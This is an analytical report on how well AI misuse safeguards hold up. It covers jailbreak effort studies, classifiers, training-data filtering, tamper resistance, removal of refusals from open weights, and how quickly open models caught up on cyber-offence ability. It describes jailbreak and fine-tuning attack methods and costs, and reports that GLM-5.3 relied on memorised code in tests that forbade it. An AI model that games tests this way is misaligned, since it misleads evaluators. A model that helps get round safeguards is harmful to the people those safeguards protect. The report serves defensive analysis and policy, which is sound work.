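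A CJS score probably wouldn't have settled the argument over Fable 5 either, because the two sides would still have needed someone they both trusted to run the tests. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak added no capability and would have scored CJS-0. If it had really unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities, it would have scored near the top of the scale.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by UK AISI in December 2025, compares how long the institute's own experts needed to defeat the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a wide range of harmful requests, to get answers about biological misuse. They needed ten minutes for the first system, because a publicly known method worked. For the second, they had to develop a new method, which took more than seven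 hours, or about 40 times as long. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

The experts succeeded both times, and by the time of the report they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. Basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent systems. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies puts the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

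AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to attack, and differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted (R² = 0.097). AISI also suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, since a strict classifier blocks fewer legitimate users. So a claim that hosted models have strong safeguards means little unless it specifies the provider and the subject, since safeguards against fraud may be much weaker than those against bioterrorism.

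The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak may also become a less useful measure of how strong safeguards are. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Fable 5's safeguards did better than earlier ones in tests Anthropic reported in June. The company's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found no universal jailbreak and succeeded on only two tasks. However, a real attacker might fully automate the attacks, which the contestants couldn't do.

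Outside testers had mixed results. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, used a jailbreak to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt its method to the final safeguards. It spent about five more days trying AISI's automated technique without finding a universal jailbreak. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. AISI warned that its progress against Fable 5 couldn't be compared with its earlier tests, because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks. All these results predate the classifier Anthropic added at the end of June.

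Even a good classifier may catch misuse late. When Anthropic had Fable 5 try to exploit flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. An agent might do some useful work for an attacker before the safeguards block it.

Test results also look better if each attacker gets only one attempt. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers using prompt injection, which means writing inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of working, then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* is just under 7%. A developer could therefore accurately report a 7% success rate per attempt, even though a skilled attacker would get past the safeguard about half the time with ten attempts.

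### What the extra effort achieves

At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, ten minutes of an expert's time costs $25 and seven hours cost $1,050. A criminal gang that hopes to extort a million dollars can easily afford either. Someone acting on impulse, with no expertise and no idea whom to hire, would probably give up at the higher price.

One expert can also share a jailbreak with many other people. The $1,050 works out to $10.50 each if 100 attackers use the jailbreak before the provider fixes the gap, but $525 each if the provider notices after two uses. Detecting a jailbreak quickly can matter as much as making one hard to find. Anthropic gave this as a reason for keeping Fable 5's traffic for 30 days.

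Failed attempts also help the provider detect attackers. The contestants who attacked Opus 4.8 failed roughly 50,000 times for each success. A real attacker who failed even 100 times from one account would give a reviewer plenty of evidence, though a careful attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts. Review can also come too late. When Anthropic banned the group in Yemen, the group already had a working simulation toolkit.

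All four layers depend on the provider keeping the model's weights to itself. Anthropic thought that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It didn't believe such states were making this a priority.

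## Whether safeguards can survive the release of model weights

Refusal training is the only one of a hosted model's four layers of protection that stays with the weights after a developer publishes them. Users can remove the refusals from current open-weight models at low cost.

Before publishing the weights, the developer can still keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, try to make the model resist alteration, and test the most dangerous version that somebody else could make. It can also release the model gradually.

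### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model not to output information it has learned. If the developer instead removes a subject from the training data, the model never learns it, and an attacker has to train the model on it. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers from the open-source AI group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, measured how much training that takes.

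Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the researchers designed a filter whose first step needed little computing power. A program searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the documents searched contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology in the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

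The researchers preferred to remove too much, so they threw out every flagged document in the main training set, 8.4% of the total, presumably including a lot of harmless biology. They used the classifier only in one version of the filter, for a smaller batch of data at the end of training.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The researchers tested the models on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they built versions that were harder to game. When the filtered models couldn't compare the possible answers, they did about as well as chance. Filtering didn't measurably reduce their performance in other subjects, reading comprehension or common sense.

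Next, the researchers simulated an attack by training the filtered models on the missing biology. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training.

The attack didn't take much computing power in absolute terms. It ran for about 17 hours on two specialised processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour for each. The researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, because the collection they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for the test questions, and nobody knows how good an attacker's text would have to be. Filtering would probably stop a novice with a laptop, but might only delay a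 well-funded group.

The filtered models could also use knowledge they had never learned if somebody put it in the prompt. They did well on 1,000 questions that the researchers wrote, each supplied with a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web might therefore find what its training left out. The researchers reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would add little. That is less reassuring if the person wouldn't understand what he found. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with web access. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

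Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. No filter could stop a model from learning to write the stranger's bank email, because it learns that from ordinary English. Hacking skills are also difficult to filter out, since defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

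### Later evidence on filtering

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. It also cut the text it used from several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data on a subject may leave enough for a model to learn it, so a developer's statement that it filtered its data means little without details of what it removed.

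Nobody knows how well filtering works in the largest models. They may learn more from each document, so the few that a filter misses could be enough to teach them the removed subject. But in early experiments by Rathi and Radford, cited in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

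The same study describes data filtering as the preferred safeguard for models that work with DNA or proteins instead of text. Evo 2's training data, for example, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. When the researchers began, nobody had tested how well this safeguard resists further training.

A developer may be able to go further than filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) filtered the data and also trained the model, at intervals, to get worse at predicting the unwanted text, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. To match an unfiltered model of one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The model performed somewhat worse on the text it was meant to keep, though this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

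If a similar result held for dangerous biology in a large model, collecting enough text could become a serious obstacle for an attacker. But the experiment hasn't shown that, and the attacker could still put the text in the prompt.

Another idea is to train the dangerous abilities into a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the public release. The developer could then keep the full version for vetted users. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.

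### Training a model to resist alteration

Filtering has to happen before training, which makes mistakes expensive to correct. Many researchers have therefore tried to protect models that already exist. Unlearning trains a model to lose its knowledge of a subject. Other methods simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for harm, and adjust the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. Researchers hope that removing these protections will take almost as much work as training a new model.

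Results so far have been disappointing. The inventors of these methods often report that a protected model withstands thousands of harmful examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of protection, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that fewer than 100 examples could reverse unlearning, and Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten were enough.

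The inventors of a safeguard can test it only against the attacks they think of, while an attacker can try many and needs just one to work. Tse and colleagues say that unlearning tends to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, which would explain why a little training brings it back.

Users can even remove such protection by accident. *Deep Ignorance* found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the protected models were trained on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the biology knowledge. The hospital could therefore weaken a model's safeguards just by fine-tuning it on old letters, and would be wise to repeat its safety tests afterwards.

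Adding circuit breaking to filtering stopped models from using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do. However, every combination failed when the researchers first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information. They also tried teaching models false facts about dangerous biology. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology taught them how to guess.

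Protection that lasts longer tends to make a model less knowledgeable and less fluent. That may be why developers don't seem to use it. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, but none mentioned training to resist alteration. (A developer may do more than it reports.)

### Testing the version an attacker could make

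If a developer can't rely on its safeguards surviving, it needs to know how dangerous the model is without them. Testing the released version can't show that, because a model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero even if it could answer them correctly without its safeguards.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model until it refused almost nothing, with little loss of its other abilities. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to do as well as possible in cybersecurity, using puzzles designed for hacking practice. They kept both versions private.

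The biology version improved much more, mainly because it no longer refused requests and used the browser better. It answered written questions very well but still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity version hardly improved. It never succeeded without hints on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Most of its failures were general, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early, and extra training in hacking did little to fix them.

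OpenAI used two comparisons to decide whether these results were acceptable. The first was with o3, its own hosted model, which it had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was about equal to o3 on a set of outside tests and weaker in cybersecurity. OpenAI could therefore argue that even a worst-case version of gpt-oss would stay below the High level.

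The second comparison was with open-weight models that anyone could already download, such as DeepSeek's R1. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. After that training, gpt-oss generally scored best, but not by much. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological risk from open models, and say the findings contributed to the decision to go ahead.

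OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss and left rival models unchanged. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, because an attacker could have improved the rivals too, so it supports the conclusion that the release added little risk. But it doesn't help with the first comparison, which depends on how close OpenAI came to the most dangerous version anyone could make. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small, they used simple tools, and they did not try to restore the biology text that the filter had removed.

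The company also had little room for error, because a few weeks before the release it had begun treating another hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology.

### Why the result of such a test ages

Suppose a developer considers a score of 60 on a test of dangerous capabilities unacceptable, and the most dangerous version of its model that it can make scores 52. If better tools and training methods add five points a year, an attacker will reach 60 with the same weights in about 19 months. A developer that publishes the weights therefore needs a margin large enough for all the years in which people might use the model.

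As developers publish stronger open models, fewer attackers have a reason to use gpt-oss, so it adds less to the total risk even if people learn to get more out of it. The August 2025 study is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with an open-weight model today, but that doesn't mean releasing gpt-oss was a mistake.

Each new model needs its own test. Wallace and colleagues accepted that a model's absolute risk matters as well as its marginal risk. They thought even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

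Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before an open release, but the tests seem to be uncommon. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported one before release.

### Gradual release and partial access

A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. The developer can then see how people use the model before committing to the release. It could also let customers fine-tune the hosted model, with few limits on the training data, to see what they would turn it into. But attackers who expect the weights to become public in a few weeks can wait, so a trial period without misuse is weak evidence that nobody intends any.

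The developer might instead publish most of the weights and keep the rest on its own computers, so that nobody can run the whole model without its help. Casper and colleagues explain that this makes the model slower, because the two parts must keep exchanging data. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing part, and nobody knows how hard that would be for a large model. Encryption could in theory let people hold a copy that works only with the developer's permission, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and the larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion.

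### Uncensored models on hosting sites

Once the weights are public, websites that host models can still limit how easily people find altered copies. Tse and colleagues see these sites and the companies that build on the models as the main remaining points of control, since they could check users' identities and monitor use. But Hugging Face, one such site, would have a lot to check, as it already had more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*. A year later, Stokel-Walker reported roughly 6,500 copies labelled as stripped of safeguards, which was probably no more than about 3% of the total.

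The labels make these models easy for both users and Hugging Face to find. If the site banned every model with such a label, uploaders could leave the label off, and the site would have to test models or work out which ones came from which. Casper and colleagues say that tracing the ancestry of every model on the site would take millions of comparisons with current methods. A developer can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but ordinary changes such as compression or fine-tuning may make it undetectable.

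Toolmakers defend removing refusals by saying that it only makes a model answer, and this defence has some merit. Refusals obstruct honest users, such as the students in Campbell and colleagues' study. Researchers also need models that don't refuse, and OpenAI had to make one to test gpt-oss.

The defence of uncensored copies works best for models without very dangerous knowledge. If a model could help someone make a weapon, removing its refusals is what people are worried about. Safety researchers could also get such a model through vetted access instead of a public download. It therefore seems reasonable for a hosting site to tolerate uncensored copies of weak models, be much stricter with the most capable ones, and treat a copy advertised for cyberattacks differently from one that merely answers more questions. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data also helps, because an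 uncensored copy can't provide information the original never learned, unless someone adds it through further training or the prompt.

### What developers can realistically achieve

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to their risk.

| Zone | What puts a model there | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
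| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take precautions | Release in stages, restrict access to approved users, or offer only a hosted version while assessing the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a limit set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons | Suspend the release; if the weights are already public, rely on defences elsewhere |

The condition for the green zone is sensible because it assumes that somebody will remove the refusals. The yellow zone is harder to apply. If a developer releases a model in stages and then publishes the weights, the earlier restrictions no longer protect anyone. Publication makes sense only if something has changed in the meantime, for example if tests have shown the model is less dangerous than the developer feared, or if defenders have used the time to prepare. Tse and colleagues allow for the second possibility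 by making the acceptable level of danger depend on how well society can cope with it.

The framework leaves the decision largely to the developer. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An agreed limit would help only if it covered every developer able to build such a model.

Tse and colleagues consider data filtering one of the most durable defences, but not sufficient on its own. Casper and colleagues think practical methods can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", but that several imperfect measures together could still reduce the risk substantially. Such measures would be useful against people with little money or skill, but much less so against an organised group.

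They also point out that companies have little incentive to develop protections that a determined attacker can eventually remove. Still, practice can change quickly. Casper and colleagues looked for five kinds of safeguard in the documentation for Z.AI's 2025 model GLM-4.5 and found no mention of any of them. A year later, the company released GLM-5.3 in stages and helped write the framework.

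## Whether restricting a model buys useful time

In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. By then Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar hacking ability, from the public for four months. Neither company could stop other developers from catching up, so holding back a model could at most give defenders time to fix software before attackers had an equally good tool.

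### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company was mainly worried about the step from finding a flaw to writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Mythos Preview could write exploits without human help. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts when Anthropic tested it on flaws it had found in the Firefox browser.

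Anthropic therefore gave the model only to the defenders in Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations at first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

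Only Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April and was open to the public, with safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that, with the providers' outer safeguards off, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into attacks. An attacker who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards therefore had a fairly good substitute for Mythos Preview from the start.

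### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June. It cost about half as much to run as the leading American models, and Axios reported that security researchers feared advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without mentioning a bad purpose. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, still far behind Mythos Preview.

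That month a column in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urged governments to prepare for a time when everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5, Anthropic's next restricted model, on their own computer.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, Axios reports, delayed releasing the weights while it tested and strengthened its security controls. It published the weights at the end of the month. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects with the model. It rated 1,097 of them medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old.

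*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 further and rewarding it for finding security flaws. In Z.ai's tests, the new model's score for exploiting flaws also doubled, which the company hadn't set out to achieve. A developer may therefore learn how dangerous a model is only after training it, when the developer has already paid for the work and has customers waiting.

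### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its own tests of the new model on 29 September. According to *GLM-5.3*, an October article on the blog of the hosting company Donweb, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), compared with 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would typically move the difference between the rates by about 2.3 percentage points, so the test can't show which model was better.

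The two models also scored close together on ExploitBench, where Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the testers used different set-ups, and Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's.

By August, however, Anthropic had a better restricted model, Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report a timed test of how many attacks each model could develop. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Mythos 5 also gained more from the extra four hours, which suggests that it was better at the harder tasks.

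The models differed more in their safeguards than in their ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These figures matter mostly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosted service or can't alter a model themselves.

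Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to hosted models, so it benefits if customers and governments distrust open weights. It also chose which tests to run. But Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. They also report that testers outside Anthropic agree about the model's ability, citing a CAISI assessment published on 17 September that described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

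*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them. It completed three at least once and failed the other ten, which was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

### How evaluators measure the capability lag

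The capability lag is roughly how long defenders have before an ability that exists only in hosted models becomes available in an open-weight one. To estimate it, AISI gives the same tasks to open-weight and hosted models, finds the hosted model that performed about as well as the open-weight one, and counts the months between their release dates.

In July, AISI did this for GLM-5.2 with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking codes, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before. The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

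AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It treated the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. The simulated network also had no defenders, so these results are better evidence of how the models rank than of how likely they are to succeed against a well-run company.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single cyber index. The index drew on about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. In October, Barry used the index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to compare GLM-5.3 with the best hosted models.

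Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best hosted models in October scored 171. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

The two estimates seem to count from different dates. March and April were six to seven months before Epoch AI published its estimate, but only about four to five months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's scores would therefore give a lag of four to five months by AISI's method. The shorter lag measures how quickly an open-weight developer caught up, and the longer one measures how far behind an attacker was in October if GLM-5.3 was still the best model available to download.

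Researchers have found similar lags by other methods. Lyptus Research rated tasks by how long they take a person and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind in hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For general abilities, *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The models' training data may have included the public tests, which would inflate their scores.

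Irregular found something similar when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. It kept doing so in other tests whose instructions expressly forbade it. A test score that depends on memory overstates how well a model would do on unfamiliar code. But real attackers also target widely used open-source programs, and a model's memory of the original code could help them too.

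AISI warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 came close within weeks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, the model did about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

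If open-weight models stay five months behind hosted ones while the hosted ones keep improving, the best model an attacker can download improves just as fast, so the danger can grow even if the lag stays the same.

### The gap between a fix and an update

After defenders fix a flaw, users still have to receive the corrected program. Many projects develop their software in public, so anyone can read a fix before it reaches users. A skilled reader can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who still have the old version. Specialists call the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users the patch gap.

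Attackers could exploit this gap long before AI, but doing so took expertise and a lot of time. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model built successful attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each came out. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of someone who visited a malicious web page.

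Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours, and the researchers allowed no more than 48. The Firefox work cost over $100,000 in total, however, because it included preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. A newcomer would have to pay some of those costs too, unless somebody shared a finished set-up. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after the researchers spent about another $100,000. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models or better instructions.

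The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder, so in this case access to an open-weight model helped defenders as well.

The researchers described their work to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards blocked the work. Epoch AI paid some of these providers to run the model, so they could have monitored the requests. A hosted service gives little protection if the provider doesn't look for misuse or can't recognise it.

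More frequent updates shorten the patch gap. Suppose a browser maker publishes fixes at random times and sends out an update every 28 days, and an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an attack. A fix published 20 days before the next update leaves users exposed for 18 days, while one published a day before it leaves no time for an attack. The average exposure is

(28 − 2)² ÷ (2 × 28) ≈ 12 days

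With weekly updates, it falls to

(7 − 2)² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 1.8 days

If the attacker needs only 12 hours, the average with weekly updates rises to about three days. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow. They suggest that developers keep security fixes private until an update is ready.

Keeping source code private gives less protection than it used to. The source code for Windows isn't public, but when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of 21 fixes for the core of Windows, the model turned eight of them into attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer. Ament and colleagues have not tested open-weight models on this task but expect the threat to grow.

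The calculation also assumes that everyone installs an update immediately. Browsers usually update themselves, but a company may have to test an update before installing it on its servers. The browser maker can shorten the delay for browsers but has much less influence on how long companies take to update their servers.

### Lambert's prediction and the October disclosures

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, thought people had exaggerated the danger. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had become open-weight in April. In his view, there would have been more attacks, but only because existing trends would have sped up, not because the risk would have changed suddenly.

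Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability and little seemed to have changed. The Donweb article, drawing on Lambert's post, reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by then. Lambert saw this as a test of the people who had predicted a disaster. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites, among others, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview.

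The test is weaker than it looks because anyone using GLM-5.3 to attack software in September faced software that defenders had been repairing with Mythos Preview since April. The April version of Firefox, for example, would still have contained flaws that Mozilla found with the restricted model. We would therefore also expect a quiet September if the restriction had worked. The quiet doesn't show that it did, because September might have been just as quiet without the restriction.

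A month is also a short time for an attack to happen and be noticed. An attacker has to get the model running, choose a target and break in, and the victim then has to detect it. Even then, investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

Two weeks after Lambert's post, developers announced a series of critical flaws in widely used software, and some people began calling the month "Black October". According to Lambert, the flaws included PHP2Shell, which affected the web programming language PHP, and one in GitLab, a platform for developing software.

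Reports of hacks increased too, and news of a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance broke on 29 October. Lambert wrote the next day that the chaos had so far affected only people running large digital products, though this could change.

Lambert partly revised the claim on 30 October, while "largely" standing by the earlier post. Lambert admitted to being nervous, accepted that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains its software, and gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse. But Lambert still expected people to muddle through, partly because an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attack, for example, would work only on people who visited the malicious page.

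Lambert and some of the people he was criticising may disagree less about what happened than about what to call it. A month in which thousands of engineers must rush to repair software is bad by ordinary standards, but much better than losing power or water. The revised view is harder to disprove, though, because it fits almost any amount of damage short of a catastrophe.

### Flaws, attacks and damage

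Announcements of flaws are a poor measure of harm. Defenders usually announce a flaw because somebody has found it and is fixing it, so a successful defence can produce as many alarming headlines as a failed one. Counting flaws found, attacks attempted and damage done separately gives a different picture of the events of 2026.

| What happened | Example | Known role of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| People found flaws | More than 10,000 serious ones found through Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview, a restricted hosted model |
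| | 2,436 in 269 software projects | GLM-5.3, used by Z.ai before it published the weights |
| | Critical ones announced in October, including PHP2Shell | No open-weight model identified |
| | One in Firefox that Epoch AI reported | GLM-5.3, after the weights were public |
| People attempted attacks | Experimental attacks on six Firefox versions | GLM-5.3, used by researchers |
| | An increase in reported hacks in October | No open-weight model identified |
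| People suffered losses or disruption | Specialists who respond to cyberattacks came under strain | No particular model identified |
| | The security incident at Binance | None identified |

GLM-5.3 clearly contributed to the discovery of flaws and to the experimental attacks. None of the damage in the table can be traced to an open-weight model, but such models may still have caused some of it, since no provider has a record of what an attacker does with a private copy. The Binance incident is poor evidence either way because, as Lambert points out, cryptocurrency companies were suffering large thefts long before these models existed.

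The October disclosures also don't support restricting open-weight models in particular, because Lambert's account doesn't link PHP2Shell to one. The Firefox experiment shows that an open-weight model could help more people attack a flaw before everyone has the fix, but the experiment harmed nobody.

Even without a successful attack, the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Lambert cites. He considers this a sign that the system is working, which is reasonable for a few weeks. But if the number of discoveries keeps growing faster than the number of people who can deal with them, tired staff will eventually miss something important.

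### How well defenders used the months

Defenders had about 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Large companies that maintain their own software used the time well. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws within weeks. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and Anthropic reports that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

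Open-source projects were slower because many depend on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had fixed 75 (14%). Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer reports because they couldn't keep up. Many more fixes were probably on the way, since most of the reports were recent and projects usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. For a flaw reported on 22 May, that period would end on 20 August, about a week before Z.ai published the weights.

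The flaws that nobody had checked were a bigger problem. Reviewers had assessed only 1,752 of the 6,202 possible flaws that Mythos Preview had flagged as serious in open-source code. Even if they had done all of that in the 45 days since the announcement, the remaining 4,450 would take another 114 days at the same pace:

4,450 ÷ 1,752 × 45 ≈ 114 days

They would have finished in mid-September, two weeks after attackers could download GLM-5.3. Maintainers would then have needed time to write and release the fixes. Anthropic may have added reviewers, and it expanded the programme in June, so the real date could have been earlier. But finding flaws had become so easy that how useful the head start was depended on the number of people available to check and fix them.

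Restricting the model even more tightly would not have helped with the backlog, and adding more partners might have made it worse. More money and staff for open-source projects would have helped, and so would companies using ordinary hosted models on their own code. Anthropic reports that companies fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with its publicly available Opus 4.7, partly because they were repairing their own software and didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

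Anthropic also used the time to work on its own safeguards. In May it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. Two months after announcing that model, it released Fable 5 with new classifiers. An open-weight developer can't use a delay in this way.

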